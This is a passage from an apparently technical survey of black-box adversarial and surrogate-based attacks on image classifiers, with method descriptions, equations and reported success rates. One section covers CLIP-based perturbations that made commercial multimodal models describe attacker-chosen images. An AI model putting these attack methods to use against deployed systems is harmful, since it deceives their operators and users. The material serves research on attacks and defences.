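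On CIFAR-10, the surrogate trained on scores was only 25% accurate, yet its adversarial examples fooled the target 59.7% of the time. The success rate depended heavily on the surrogate's architecture. Against a VGG-16, a VGG-13 surrogate succeeded on 93.1% of images and a ResNet-18 on 31.7%. DaST's stopping rule uses the surrogate's accuracy, which an attacker without labelled images could not measure.

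Later attacks changed the generator's loss further. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), *DisGUIDE*, mentioned earlier, looks for images on which the attacker's own copies of the target disagree. The attacker can differentiate that disagreement directly because the copies' weights are known. DFMS-HL keeps the classes balanced and trains its generator to imitate a collection of random shapes on coloured backgrounds. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) argues that using even this artificial collection means the attack is not truly data-free.

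### Taking adversarial examples from the generator

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, use the generator itself to make adversarial examples. They train it to produce realistic images close to the target's class boundaries. A second network imitates the target and supplies the gradients for this training. Two terms in the generator's loss set this attack apart from DaST:

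- The first lowers the margin between the intended class and its nearest rival, which moves the images towards a boundary.
- The second spreads the rivals evenly over the other classes, so that the images cover many boundaries.

To attack a photograph, the method searches the generator's inputs for the most similar image the generator can produce in each of the other classes, then keeps the closest one. The attack fails if this image lies outside the perturbation limit, so it depends on the generator's ability to reproduce a given photograph almost exactly.

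With one million queries, the untargeted attack succeeded on 90% to 92% of CIFAR-10 images when the target returned scores and on about 89% when it returned hard labels. Targeted attacks succeeded on 54% to 64%. Using the generator directly helped considerably, since an ordinary white-box attack on the imitating network reached only 74% in the untargeted setting with scores. Moraffah and Liu count their attack as a single step, compared with hundreds for other methods, but this count excludes the search through the generator's inputs.

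The method is not data-free, because the generator is trained partly to imitate real images and adversarial examples made from them. An attacker who has such images could also use them as queries.

### Training images from a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text description. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, use a ready-made one, Stable Diffusion, so they need no queries to train a generator. Their attack has four stages:

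1. Generate 200,000 images from prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by a class name, and shrink them to the target's input size.
2. Train the surrogate on these images, using the class names in the prompts as labels.
3. Query the target once with each image in a subset that covers the classes evenly, and continue training on the answers.
4. Run a standard white-box attack on the surrogate and send the results to the target.

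The surrogate was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before the first query. Its accuracy was 84.2% after 10,000 queries and 87.8% after 200,000, while the success rate of untargeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rose from 68.8% to 99.3%. Truong and colleagues needed 20 million queries to reach a similar accuracy of 88.1%, though against a slightly more accurate target.

It is unclear what the target returned in the tests with 10,000 to 200,000 queries. Elsewhere, Shi and colleagues report separate results for scores and hard labels:

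| Target's answers | Accuracy after 5,000 queries | Untargeted success after 150,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 81.5% | 70.8% |
| Scores | 88.8% | 98.7% |

The accuracies of 84.2% and 87.8% fit the hard-label results, because the surrogate trained on scores had already exceeded both after 5,000 queries. But the success rate of 99.3% fits the results with scores. The accuracies and the success rate may therefore come from different settings, and an attacker who sees only hard labels would probably have a success rate nearer 71%.

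Much of the surrogate's accuracy came from the diffusion model. When Shi and colleagues left out the initial training on prompt labels, accuracy with 5,000 queries fell from 81.8% to 47.9%. On one set of ten ImageNet classes, the full method reached 73.6% with only 30 queries, or three labels per class. But the attack's success rate peaked within the first five passes through the generated images during initial training, then declined even as accuracy continued to rise.

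### Whether the baselines had a fair chance

Shi and colleagues compared their surrogates with those of five data-free extraction methods, including DisGUIDE, DFMS-HL and the attack by Truong and colleagues. With 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, all five methods produced surrogates with accuracies between 10% and 13%, close to random guessing. This is unsurprising, because the methods were built for budgets of millions of queries. At the settings Truong and colleagues used, one round of training takes 1,792 queries, so 5,000 are not enough to complete three rounds.

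In a second, more informative comparison, the baselines received 500,000 queries on CIFAR-10, 100 times as many as the diffusion method, which still outperformed them by a reported 32%. But 500,000 queries is also far below the budgets at which the baselines do well.

Shi and colleagues' baselines for attack success included two methods that send real images to the target. Neither fooled it on more than 12% of CIFAR-10 images after 150,000 queries. The baselines did not include SemiAdv, which trains its surrogate on a large pool of real images and succeeded on 84% with 1,600 queries in its own tests. The results therefore show that a public image generator can replace many queries, but not that generated images are better than real ones.

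### Are generated images data-free?

Researchers use "data-free" in two senses, according to Oliynyk and colleagues. In the strict sense, the attack uses no real data at any stage. In the looser sense, the surrogate never trains on real data, but a generator may have. Oliynyk and colleagues use the looser sense in their classification but warn that a pretrained generator makes a large hidden contribution.

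The diffusion attack is data-free only in the looser sense. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast collection of captioned pictures from the web, and the attack relies on that training for both its images and their labels. The attacker must also know the names of the target's classes. The loop of Truong and colleagues starts with random weights and needs no class names. Most of the difference in query budgets is therefore due to what the attacker has at the start.

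Thesia and Suthar also use Stable Diffusion, but they use the target's outputs to guide what it generates. Their attack, DiMEx, searches Stable Diffusion's compressed representation of images for those on which the target's probabilities are spread most evenly over the classes, since these should lie near a class boundary. It then queries the target with a cluster of slight variations of each image, so that the surrogate can learn the shape of the boundary there.

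With 2,000 queries on SVHN, the surrogate agreed with the target on 52.1% of inputs, a reported 16% more than the best earlier data-free method. It is still a poor copy, since Truong and colleagues exceeded 84% accuracy on the same dataset with random inputs, though probably with many more queries. Thesia and Suthar also describe the target as returning only hard labels, but the search as they define it needs scores, because a hard label doesn't show how evenly the probabilities are spread.

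A search of this kind may be easier to detect than a fixed set of generated images. Each query depends on earlier answers, so successive images tend to move in a consistent direction within the target's internal representation, while images from ordinary users should not. Thesia and Suthar propose a defence that checks for this drift and for agreement between the target and several smaller models. They report that it reduced the attack's success to 21.6%.

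Public generators are likely to help least when the target's classes are rare on the web. Thesia and Suthar give medical and industrial images as examples of data for which an attacker may find no public substitute. Both diffusion studies used targets that classify everyday objects, animals, house numbers or traffic signs, so neither shows how well a public generator would work for medical or industrial images.

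## Public pretrained models combined with the target's scores

Anyone can download trained image classifiers. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, counted 56 ImageNet classifiers in Torchvision, a widely used software library. An attacker who uses such models as surrogates needs no images, labels or queries to train them. If the target returns its scores, a few queries can often correct the surrogates' mistakes.

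The classifiers are free to the attacker because ImageNet's creators paid crowd workers to check its labels, and the groups that released the models paid for the computing time to train them. Each additional ImageNet classifier gives the attacker another architecture but no new labels. In the ImageNet experiments below, the targets are also pretrained ImageNet classifiers, so the targets and surrogates were trained on the same data.

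### One surrogate with a fallback

The simplest attack of this kind is GFCS ("gradient first, coimage second"), from *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*. It estimates no gradient and learns nothing from earlier queries:

1. Compute the gradient of a surrogate's margin and scale it to length 1.
2. Query the target after a fixed step along this direction and, if that does not help, after a step the opposite way. Keep the first step that brings the target closer to a mistake.
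3. If neither step helps, repeat the test with the next surrogate.
4. If every surrogate fails, test random directions from the surrogates' "coimage" until one helps, then return to step 1.

A surrogate's coimage contains all directions to which its scores respond at the current image, if the response is treated as linear. To draw a random direction from it, the attacker gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1 and computes the gradient of the weighted sum of the logits. An ImageNet surrogate has 1,000 classes, so its coimage has at most 1,000 dimensions, compared with 268,203 for the input of Inception-v3. If the coimage contains 10% of the squared length of the target's gradient, a random direction drawn from it still captures, on average, about 27 times as much of that squared length as one drawn from the full space.

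The tests used 2,000 images per target, with the same ℓ2 limit formula and 10,000-query cap as the P-RGF experiments. The table gives median query counts for untargeted attacks with a ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. ODS-RGF, a 2020 attack, uses the random directions from step 4 as test directions for RGF.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, its own settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
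| P-RGF, settings from ODS-RGF | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

Every attack succeeded on at least 98.6% of images. Most of ODS-RGF's apparent advantage over P-RGF came from its default settings. With the same settings, P-RGF nearly matched ODS-RGF on two targets and needed half as many queries on ResNet-50.

The fallback matters most when the attacker has one surrogate. Without the fallback, GFCS with one surrogate succeeded on 59% of images against VGG-16, 76% against ResNet-50 and 38% against Inception-v3. With four surrogates, the success rates were 99%, 97% and 80%. A surrogate's gradient at a given image is always the same, so if steps in both directions along it fail, a single surrogate provides no other direction.

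### LeBA: updating the surrogate

GFCS uses each score only to accept or reject a step. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced LeBA ("learnable black-box attack"), which uses the scores to retrain the surrogate during the attack.

The underlying attack, SimBA++, runs ten steps of a transfer attack on the surrogate at regular intervals and tests the result with one query. Between these runs, it picks single pixel values at random, favouring those where the surrogate's gradient is large. It spreads each change over the neighbouring pixels, tests adding and subtracting it, and keeps it if the target's loss improves.

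LeBA stores the results of these small tests and updates the surrogate after every 24. Let Δ be the change to the image, g_s the gradient of the logarithm of the surrogate's probability for the true class, and P and P′ the target's probabilities for that class before and after the change. For a small Δ, a surrogate with the right gradient would satisfy

g_s · Δ ≈ γ · (log P′ − log P)

The factor γ accounts for an overall difference in length between the surrogate's gradients and the target's. LeBA estimates it by dividing the sum of the absolute changes the surrogate predicts by the sum of the absolute changes observed in the target. It then adjusts the surrogate's weights to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. This requires differentiating a gradient, which standard deep-learning software can do.

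Suppose the surrogate predicts that two changes will lower the log-probability by 0.12 and 0.06, but the target's falls by 0.02 and 0.04. Then γ is 0.18/0.06 = 3, and the surrogate should have predicted three times the target's falls, or 0.06 and 0.12. Training therefore makes the surrogate's gradient smaller along the first change and larger along the second. A second, smaller loss term moves the surrogate's probability for the true class towards the target's.

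Twenty-four small changes cover very little of an input with 268,203 values. The update can help elsewhere only because the same weights determine the surrogate's gradient everywhere, so a correction in one place carries over to others.

Yang and colleagues used the 1,000 images from the P-RGF experiments, enlarged to 299 × 299 pixels. Their surrogate was a ResNet-152, and they set an ℓ2 limit of 16.4 and allowed at most 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates and mean queries per success.

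| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogate | 99.4%; 352 | 99.8%; 401 | 100.0%; 142 |
| P-RGF, tiled | 99.0%; 637 | 99.3%; 271 | 99.8%; 393 |
| SimBA++, fixed surrogate | 99.2%; 296 | 99.9%; 187 | 99.9%; 166 |
| LeBA, updated surrogate | 99.4%; 244 | 99.9%; 179 | 99.9%; 146 |

Updating the surrogate saved far fewer queries than having one. Across five targets, updating reduced SimBA++'s mean query count by 5% to 18%. On VGG-16, LeBA needed about as many queries as the Square Attack, which uses no surrogate.

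The benefit of updating also depended on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the target, attacks averaged 337 queries without updates and 338 with them, although the success rate rose from 98.7% to 99.1%. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that updating improved query efficiency for every surrogate they tried.

The surrogate's updates also help with new images. After 1,000 attacks on Inception-v3, Yang and colleagues froze the updated surrogate and used it to attack 1,000 other images. These attacks took a mean of 151 queries, compared with 183 for the original surrogate. On VGG-16, the means were 96 and 99.

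The later tests of GFCS show a larger benefit. After training on 1,000 separate images, LeBA needed a median of 8 queries on VGG-16 and 27 on Inception-v3, compared with 30 and 59 for SimBA++. GFCS needed 6 and 18 without any training.

### BASES: reweighting a fixed ensemble

BASES ("blackbox attacks via surrogate ensemble search"), the method of Cai and colleagues, leaves the surrogates unchanged and adjusts how much each one counts. With N surrogates, losses L₁ to L_N and weights w₁ to w_N that add up to 1, it looks for the permitted image that minimises

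w₁L₁(x) + … + w_N L_N(x)

Each choice of weights gives a different adversarial image, so the attacker can search over N weights instead of 150,528 pixel values:

1. Start with equal weights, take ten gradient steps on the weighted loss and query the target with the result.
2. If the attack has not succeeded, choose one surrogate and make two new images, one with its weight slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered. Rescale the weights each time so that they add up to 1.
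3. Query the target with both images and keep the weights that gave the lower loss.
4. Move on to the next surrogate and repeat.

With 20 surrogates, each weight starts at 0.05 and changes by 0.005 at a time. Every query is a complete adversarial image that may already succeed, whereas a finite-difference attack uses most of its queries to estimate the gradient.

The main tests were targeted attacks on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, or about 0.063. BASES could use up to 50 queries per image, and the other attacks up to 500. One of those other attacks, TREMBA, searches the compressed representation of a generator that its developers had trained on four surrogates. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries.

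| Attack | Surrogates | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 4 | 89.2%; 92 | 90.5%; 70 | 85.1%; 100 |
| GFCS | 20 | 89.1%; 101 | 95.2%; 76 | 92.9%; 86 |
| BASES | 20 | 95.9%; 3.0 | 99.4%; 1.8 | 99.7%; 1.8 |

Untargeted attacks with BASES took 1.2 queries on average and succeeded on at least 99.8% of images.

Most of these successes come from transfer from the ensemble. On DenseNet-121, the first image in each attack, made with equal weights on the surrogates, succeeded 75.5% of the time. If the mean of 1.8 queries covers only successful attacks, the other successes took about four queries each. GFCS had the same 20 surrogates but used only one for each query.

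BASES also replaces queries with local computation. Each query with 20 surrogates requires 200 gradient computations, which take about 18 seconds on the graphics card that Cai and colleagues used. At three queries per image, 1,000 images would take about 15 hours.

### Four, ten and twenty models

Cai and colleagues varied the size of the ensemble in targeted attacks on 100 images. With four surrogates, all three targets were hard to fool at first, but success rose quickly with more queries. With ten surrogates, BASES succeeded on 98% of images on DenseNet-121. With 20, it reached 100% on DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50 and 96% on VGG-19. The time per query rose from 2.4 seconds with four models to 9.6 seconds with ten and 18 seconds with 20.

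The first four models in the ensemble were a VGG-16, a ResNet-18, a SqueezeNet and a GoogLeNet. The next six included a DenseNet-161 and a ResNeXt-101, which are closely related to two of the targets. Some of the improvement from four to ten models may therefore come from these two models rather than from the larger ensemble, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

A test on targets that return only hard labels also suggests that the type of surrogate matters. Cai and colleagues ran BASES against their own copy of VGG-19, saved the sequence of images and tried them in order on six other networks. Five of the six misclassified nearly all of the 100 images as intended. On ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, success rose from 18% with the first image of the sequence to 63% by the end. Only one of the 20 surrogates was a vision transformer.

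Cai and colleagues also tried untargeted attacks on Google's Cloud Vision service, whose labels are very different from ImageNet's. The attacks changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, with a mean of 2.9 queries. This measure is lenient because the new top label may also be correct.

An attacker needs a varied collection of public models for this method. Cai and colleagues note that many exist for image classification but perhaps not for other tasks.

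### Giving an older attack the same surrogates

Comparisons between attacks can mislead when only one of them has surrogates. The 2020 paper that introduced ODS-RGF compared it with the Square Attack, which used no surrogates. ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 queries and the Square Attack 2,317, so ODS-RGF appeared nearly twice as efficient.

Suya, Suri and colleagues repeated the comparison and gave both attacks the same four surrogates. The hybrid scheme described earlier, which runs the Square Attack only on images where transfer fails, averaged 117 queries, less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's average. ODS-RGF failed on 2.3% of images and the hybrid scheme on none. The idea for the scheme came from the 2019 hybrid attack, which predates ODS-RGF.

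The same objection applies to LeBA's comparison with the Square Attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that the two methods could be combined but did not test this, so their results do not show whether LeBA would outperform a Square Attack that starts from the same ResNet-152.

Cai and colleagues tested such a combination by starting the Square Attack from their ensemble's first image and allowing it up to 500 queries. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-121, it succeeded on only a third of the images that had not transferred. Its overall success rate was 83.8% with a mean of 24.5 queries, compared with 99.4% and 1.8 for BASES. The starting image alone therefore does not explain the advantage of BASES. For targeted attacks with small query budgets, searching over an ensemble's weights seems to work better than searching over pixels.

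### Targets built on a public backbone

The surrogates discussed so far had the same task as the target, but an attacker can also use a public backbone, a network already trained to turn images into useful features. Many developers adapt such a backbone to their own classes, so an attacker who downloads the same one has much of the target's network.

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones. The backbones had learned by self-supervision, most of them on ImageNet images, through tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting how an image had been rotated. The classifiers covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of pet photographs and a set of flower photographs. The researchers retrained the whole network for some classifiers and trained only newly added final layers for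 others.

Their "backbone attack" needs neither the target's classes nor any queries. Within an ℓ∞ limit, it changes an image x into x′ so as to maximise

1 − cos(B(x), B(x′))

where B(x) is the backbone's list of features for x and cos is the cosine similarity. This moves the features as far as possible from their original direction, and any classifier that relies on them is likely to change its prediction.

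The attack transferred better than almost all attacks from surrogates adapted from the same backbone, and it was often nearly as successful as a white-box attack. Knowing the backbone's weights was at least as useful as knowing everything else about the target's training. Surrogates with the right data and training method, but slightly different final weights, did no better than the backbone alone.

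The adapted surrogates transferred well when the target's developer had trained only the final layers, but much less well when the developer had retrained the whole network. They also did worse on the pet and flower datasets. An attacker can exploit the shared features without the labels that the developer needs for the new task.

Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that the backbone attack outperforms strong black-box attacks, but their evidence is weak. They compared it with the Square Attack at ten queries per image, far fewer than the 142 to 670 that the Square Attack needed on average on the five targets of Yang and colleagues. GFCS uses the target's scores to correct a classifier's direction, but Arakelyan and colleagues did not try this with the backbone's direction.

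### Surrogates trained on captions

Image-text models, of which CLIP is one of the best known, learn to match pictures with their captions. The training data come from the web, where the people who published the pictures also wrote the text, so developers get a form of labelling without paying annotators.

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used three public CLIP models as surrogates to attack commercial models that describe images. They aimed to make each model describe a picture the attacker had chosen instead of the one it was shown. The main tests used 100 images and no feedback from the targets. The table gives success rates at three ℓ∞ limits.

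| Limit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

Halving the largest limit lowered the attack's success rate by 13 percentage points on GPT-4o but removed nearly all its success on Claude 3.5. On newer models, the attack's success rate at the largest limit was 95% for GPT-4.5 and 37% for Claude 3.7. All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

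The measure of success was also generous. Each commercial model described both the altered image and the chosen picture, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions. Any score above 0.3 counted as success. Under the strictest alternative, which required the description to match every keyword for the chosen picture, the success rates at the largest limit were 13%, 11% and 3%.

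### A diffusion model guided by scores

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a public model with the target's scores and uses no surrogate classifier. It uses the public model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, to keep the altered image looking natural.

The attack first converts the image into Stable Diffusion's compressed representation and adds noise by running the last five denoising steps in reverse. It then repeats those five steps forward to remove the noise, running a score-based attack such as NES on the representation before the first step and after each of the five. Each run uses at most 120 queries, for a maximum of 720 per image.

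The attack does not limit how much the pixels change, so its results are not comparable with those of LeBA or BASES. Chen, Cheng and colleagues measure image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set. Lower values are better, and the unaltered images scored 57.8.

The 11 ImageNet classifiers tested had a mean accuracy of 89.4% on the 1,000 images before the attack. The best version of the attack without further guidance, which estimates gradients from one-sided differences, reduced accuracy to 12.1% with an FID of 59.6. The strongest baseline, APA-GC, also edits images with a diffusion model but follows a surrogate's gradient. It reduced accuracy to 17.7% with an FID of 72.0.

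The new attack sent the target 720 queries in this comparison, while APA-GC sent none. With 360 queries, the new attack left the target's accuracy at 21.3%, higher than APA-GC did, but still had a better FID. It therefore needed the larger budget to beat APA-GC on attack success, but not on image quality.

The attacker can also use what Stable Diffusion has learned from captions. Before each denoising step, the attack queries the target once to find its highest-scoring wrong class, then uses that class's name to steer the denoising towards it. This steering took at most five extra queries per image and reduced accuracy from 12.1% to 6.1%, but it raised the FID to 67.4. When the attack used the steering without the score-based search, a ResNet-50 still classified 85% of the images correctly.

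The usual ranking of query attacks changed in the compressed representation. The Square Attack left an accuracy of 24.1% with 720 queries, compared with 14.3% for SignHunter and 12.6% for NES. Chen, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the Square Attack changing one patch at a time, while other methods change every value of the representation at once. None of their baselines combined a surrogate with the target's scores, so it remains open whether doing so would produce equally natural images with fewer queries.

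## How accurate a surrogate has to be

The surrogates in the preceding attacks range from networks that misclassify most of their inputs to some of the best public ImageNet models. Even the weak ones sometimes worked well. DaST's surrogate, trained on generated images, was 25% accurate on CIFAR-10, yet adversarial examples made with it fooled the target 60% of the time. Accuracy is one of four measures that researchers use to judge a surrogate, and a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the others.

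### Four measures

- **Test accuracy** is the share of images whose true class the surrogate predicts. Measuring it takes labelled images but no queries.
- **Agreement** is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the target predict the same class. Measuring it takes one query per input but no labels.
- **Gradient alignment** is the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients at a given image. A researcher with both models can calculate it, while an attacker must estimate it from the target's scores.
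- **Attack success** is the share of attacked images that the target misclassifies. It depends on the attack, the perturbation limit and the target as well as on the surrogate.

A surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with the target are closely linked. If the surrogate has accuracy a and the target has accuracy b, their agreement must lie between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|. For a surrogate that is 66% accurate and a target that is 96% accurate, agreement must be between 62% and 70%. But both measures depend only on predictions for a fixed set of images, whereas the gradient describes how the scores change as an image is altered.

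Suppose every image has two values, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always 0. The surrogate's score for "cat" is x₁ and the target's is x₁ + 3x₂, and each model predicts cat when its score is positive and dog otherwise. The two scores are identical on these images, so the models make the same predictions and have the same accuracy. But their gradients are (1, 0) and (1, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32.

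On the image (0.2, 0), both models predict cat with a score of 0.2. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, an attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient moves the image to (0.1, 0). The target's score falls to 0.1, so the target still predicts cat. An attacker who knows the target's gradient can lower the score by 0.32 with a step of the same length, which changes the prediction to dog.

A surrogate with the score x₁ − 3x₂ also agrees with the target on every image, but its gradient has a cosine similarity of −0.8 with the target's. An example made on this surrogate raises the target's cat score from 0.2 to 0.45. A surrogate with the score x₁ + 3x₂ + 100 is useless as a classifier because it labels every image in the dataset a cat, but its gradient matches the target's exactly.

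### Gradient alignment and model complexity

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, gave an early explanation of why alignment matters. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by about δ·g, where g is its gradient. Under an ℓ2 limit ε, the best step on the surrogate is εv, where v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1. The rise in the target's loss is then

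ε · (v·g) = ε · α · ‖g‖

where α is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. An attacker with full access to the target can raise the loss by ε‖g‖, so α is the share of the white-box effect that transfers.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. If those signs are correct for entries that make up a share p of the target gradient's total absolute value, the attack achieves a fraction 2p − 1 of the white-box effect. With p = 0.6, that fraction is 20%.

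The length of the target's gradient also affects how much an attack lowers its score. If the two models in the first example swap roles, the share that transfers is still 0.32, but the target's score falls by only 0.03 instead of 0.1, because the new target's gradient is shorter. Demontis and colleagues found that, within one type of model, stronger regularisation, which penalises complex solutions during training, tends to shorten the gradient and make the target harder to attack.

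A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when the attacker trains the surrogate on a different sample from the same source. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may find a weakness that exists only in that surrogate.

In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained target models on 5,900 images of the handwritten digits 8 and 9. They trained surrogates on another 5,900 images from the same collection, without querying the targets. For each type of model, they trained a simple and a complex version. The simpler versions usually made better surrogates, even though the two had similar test accuracy. They reported the same pattern on Android malware and photographs of faces. Most of these models were far smaller than current image classifiers.

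### Surrogates hardened by adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, but it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *Defense That Attacks* reports that adversarial training also makes a model a better surrogate. The experiment used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each with standard and with adversarial training. The adversarially trained surrogates classified only 59% to 65% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, but their adversarial examples caused more errors than those from the standard surrogates, whether or not the target was adversarially trained.

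Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks and 181 models and got a different result. Hardened surrogates did better against hardened targets but much worse against standard ones. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found the same pattern. The table shows the ImageNet results of all three studies. The first two rows of results give the targets' error rates, which include images the targets would have misclassified without an attack.

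| Study | Perturbation limit in the attack | Standard targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defense That Attacks* | 16/255 | 67% with standard surrogates, 73% with hardened ones | 52% with standard surrogates, 87% with hardened ones |
| Fenaux and colleagues | 4/255 | 57% with standard surrogates, 30% to 32% with hardened ones | 30% with standard surrogates, 32% to 33% with hardened ones |
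| Djilani and colleagues | 4/255 | Success rate 35 points lower with hardened surrogates | Success rate 6 points higher with hardened surrogates |

The studies agree about hardened targets. The effect in the second study looks small because its hardened targets misclassified 28% of images without any attack. Attacks made with standard surrogates raised that error rate by 1.7 percentage points, and those made with hardened surrogates raised it by 3.4 to 4.4 points.

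The results do conflict on standard targets, probably because the studies were designed differently. *Defense That Attacks* hardened its surrogates against perturbations of 2/255 and then attacked with a limit of 16/255. The other two studies used public models built to withstand stronger attacks, and tested them with a limit of 4/255. A mildly hardened model may be similar enough to standard models for its examples to transfer to them, and with a large limit, less precisely aimed perturbations can still succeed. None of the three studies varies the strength of the hardening and the attack limit separately, so it is unclear which matters more.

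Fenaux and colleagues also report that a surrogate's robustness does not correlate with transfer, but they compared only hardened models, so this result need not contradict *Defense That Attacks*. They ranked the hardened CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong white-box attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking and used it to attack the other hardened models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Hardening a surrogate could therefore help against hardened targets even if further hardening adds nothing.

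The test is also too small to rule out a moderate relationship. With ten surrogates, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Matching the surrogate to the target

For most of their attacks, Djilani and colleagues used the same architecture, a wide residual network, for the standard and hardened surrogates, so the difference in success comes mainly from the training. Against a standard ResNet-50, the GHOST attack succeeded on 49% of images with the standard surrogate and 18% with the hardened one. Against a hardened Swin-L, a large vision transformer, the hardened surrogate worked better, with a success rate of 8.2% compared with 0.5% for the standard one.

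BASES, which reweights an ensemble by the target's scores, improved from 1.3% to 12.6% against Swin-L when its surrogates were hardened. Some of that gain may have come from including Swin-B in the hardened ensemble, since it is a smaller model of the same family as Swin-L and had the same kind of training.

The researchers also compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images. The gradients of hardened targets were closer to those of hardened surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the architectures were very different. This fits the explanation of Demontis and colleagues.

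LGV, an attack that briefly retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate, is an exception. Against the standard ResNet-50, it succeeded on 81% of images with a hardened surrogate and 87% with a standard one. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the retraining undoes much of the hardening. Fenaux and colleagues saw a similar effect and suspect the same cause. If so, an attacker who can download only a hardened model can still turn it into a good surrogate for standard targets.

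### One surrogate, many success rates

The choice of attack can matter as much as the choice of surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than 100 transfer attacks under the same conditions, most of them with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The published averages include the surrogate, but the table averages over only the other 12 targets, which include hardened models and other defences.

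| Untargeted attack on the ResNet-50 surrogate | Success on the surrogate | Mean success on the other 12 targets |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | 49% | 29% |
| Ten gradient steps (I-FGSM) | 100% | 22% |
| Ten steps with momentum (MI-FGSM) | 100% | 33% |
| Many altered copies of the image at each step (OPS) | 100% | 90% |

The surrogate's accuracy and its agreement with each target are the same in every row. Taking ten plain steps instead of one doubled success on the surrogate but reduced it on the other models. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since repeated steps exploit details that only the surrogate has. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next, reduces the problem. OPS instead combines gradients from many transformed and slightly perturbed copies of the image, so that the peculiarities of individual gradients tend to cancel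 out.

An attacker can get a better direction from the same surrogate by averaging gradients or altering the model, so the cosine similarity of two models' gradients at the original image does not set a fixed limit on transfer. DRA, for example, retrains the surrogate so that its gradient better reflects how common different images of a class are in the data. With momentum, examples made on the retrained ResNet-50 fooled the other 12 targets 86% of the time on average, compared with 33% for those made on the original.

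The success rate still depends heavily on the target's architecture and the attacker's goal. The ten plain steps fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 37% of images but a vision transformer on only 8%. OPS succeeded on an average of 34% of images when the target had to predict a chosen class, compared with 90% when any wrong class would do.

### Knowing the target's training data

An experiment on speech recognition shows how transfer changes as the attacker learns more about the target. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, adapted public speech models to individual languages and trained them to resist attacks. They then compared four attackers:

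- The first has only the public base model from which the target was made.
- The second also knows the training procedure and trains a surrogate on recordings from another source. The target learned from short prompts read by volunteers, and this surrogate from audiobooks.
- The third trains a surrogate on the target's own data, with the same architecture, starting weights and settings. Only the random choices during training differ.
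- The fourth has the target itself.

The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Whisper and Wav2Vec2 are the two base models.

| Attacker's model | Polish, Whisper | Polish, Wav2Vec2 | Portuguese, Whisper | Portuguese, Wav2Vec2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
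| Public base model | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Surrogate trained on other data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Surrogate trained on the target's data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The target itself | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

On average, the white-box attack added 41 percentage points to the error rate. The surrogate trained on audiobooks achieved 68% of that effect, and the one trained on the target's data achieved 79%. Using the target's exact training data instead of audiobooks therefore added only about 4.5 points, while moving from the base model to a surrogate trained in the same way as the target added about 19.

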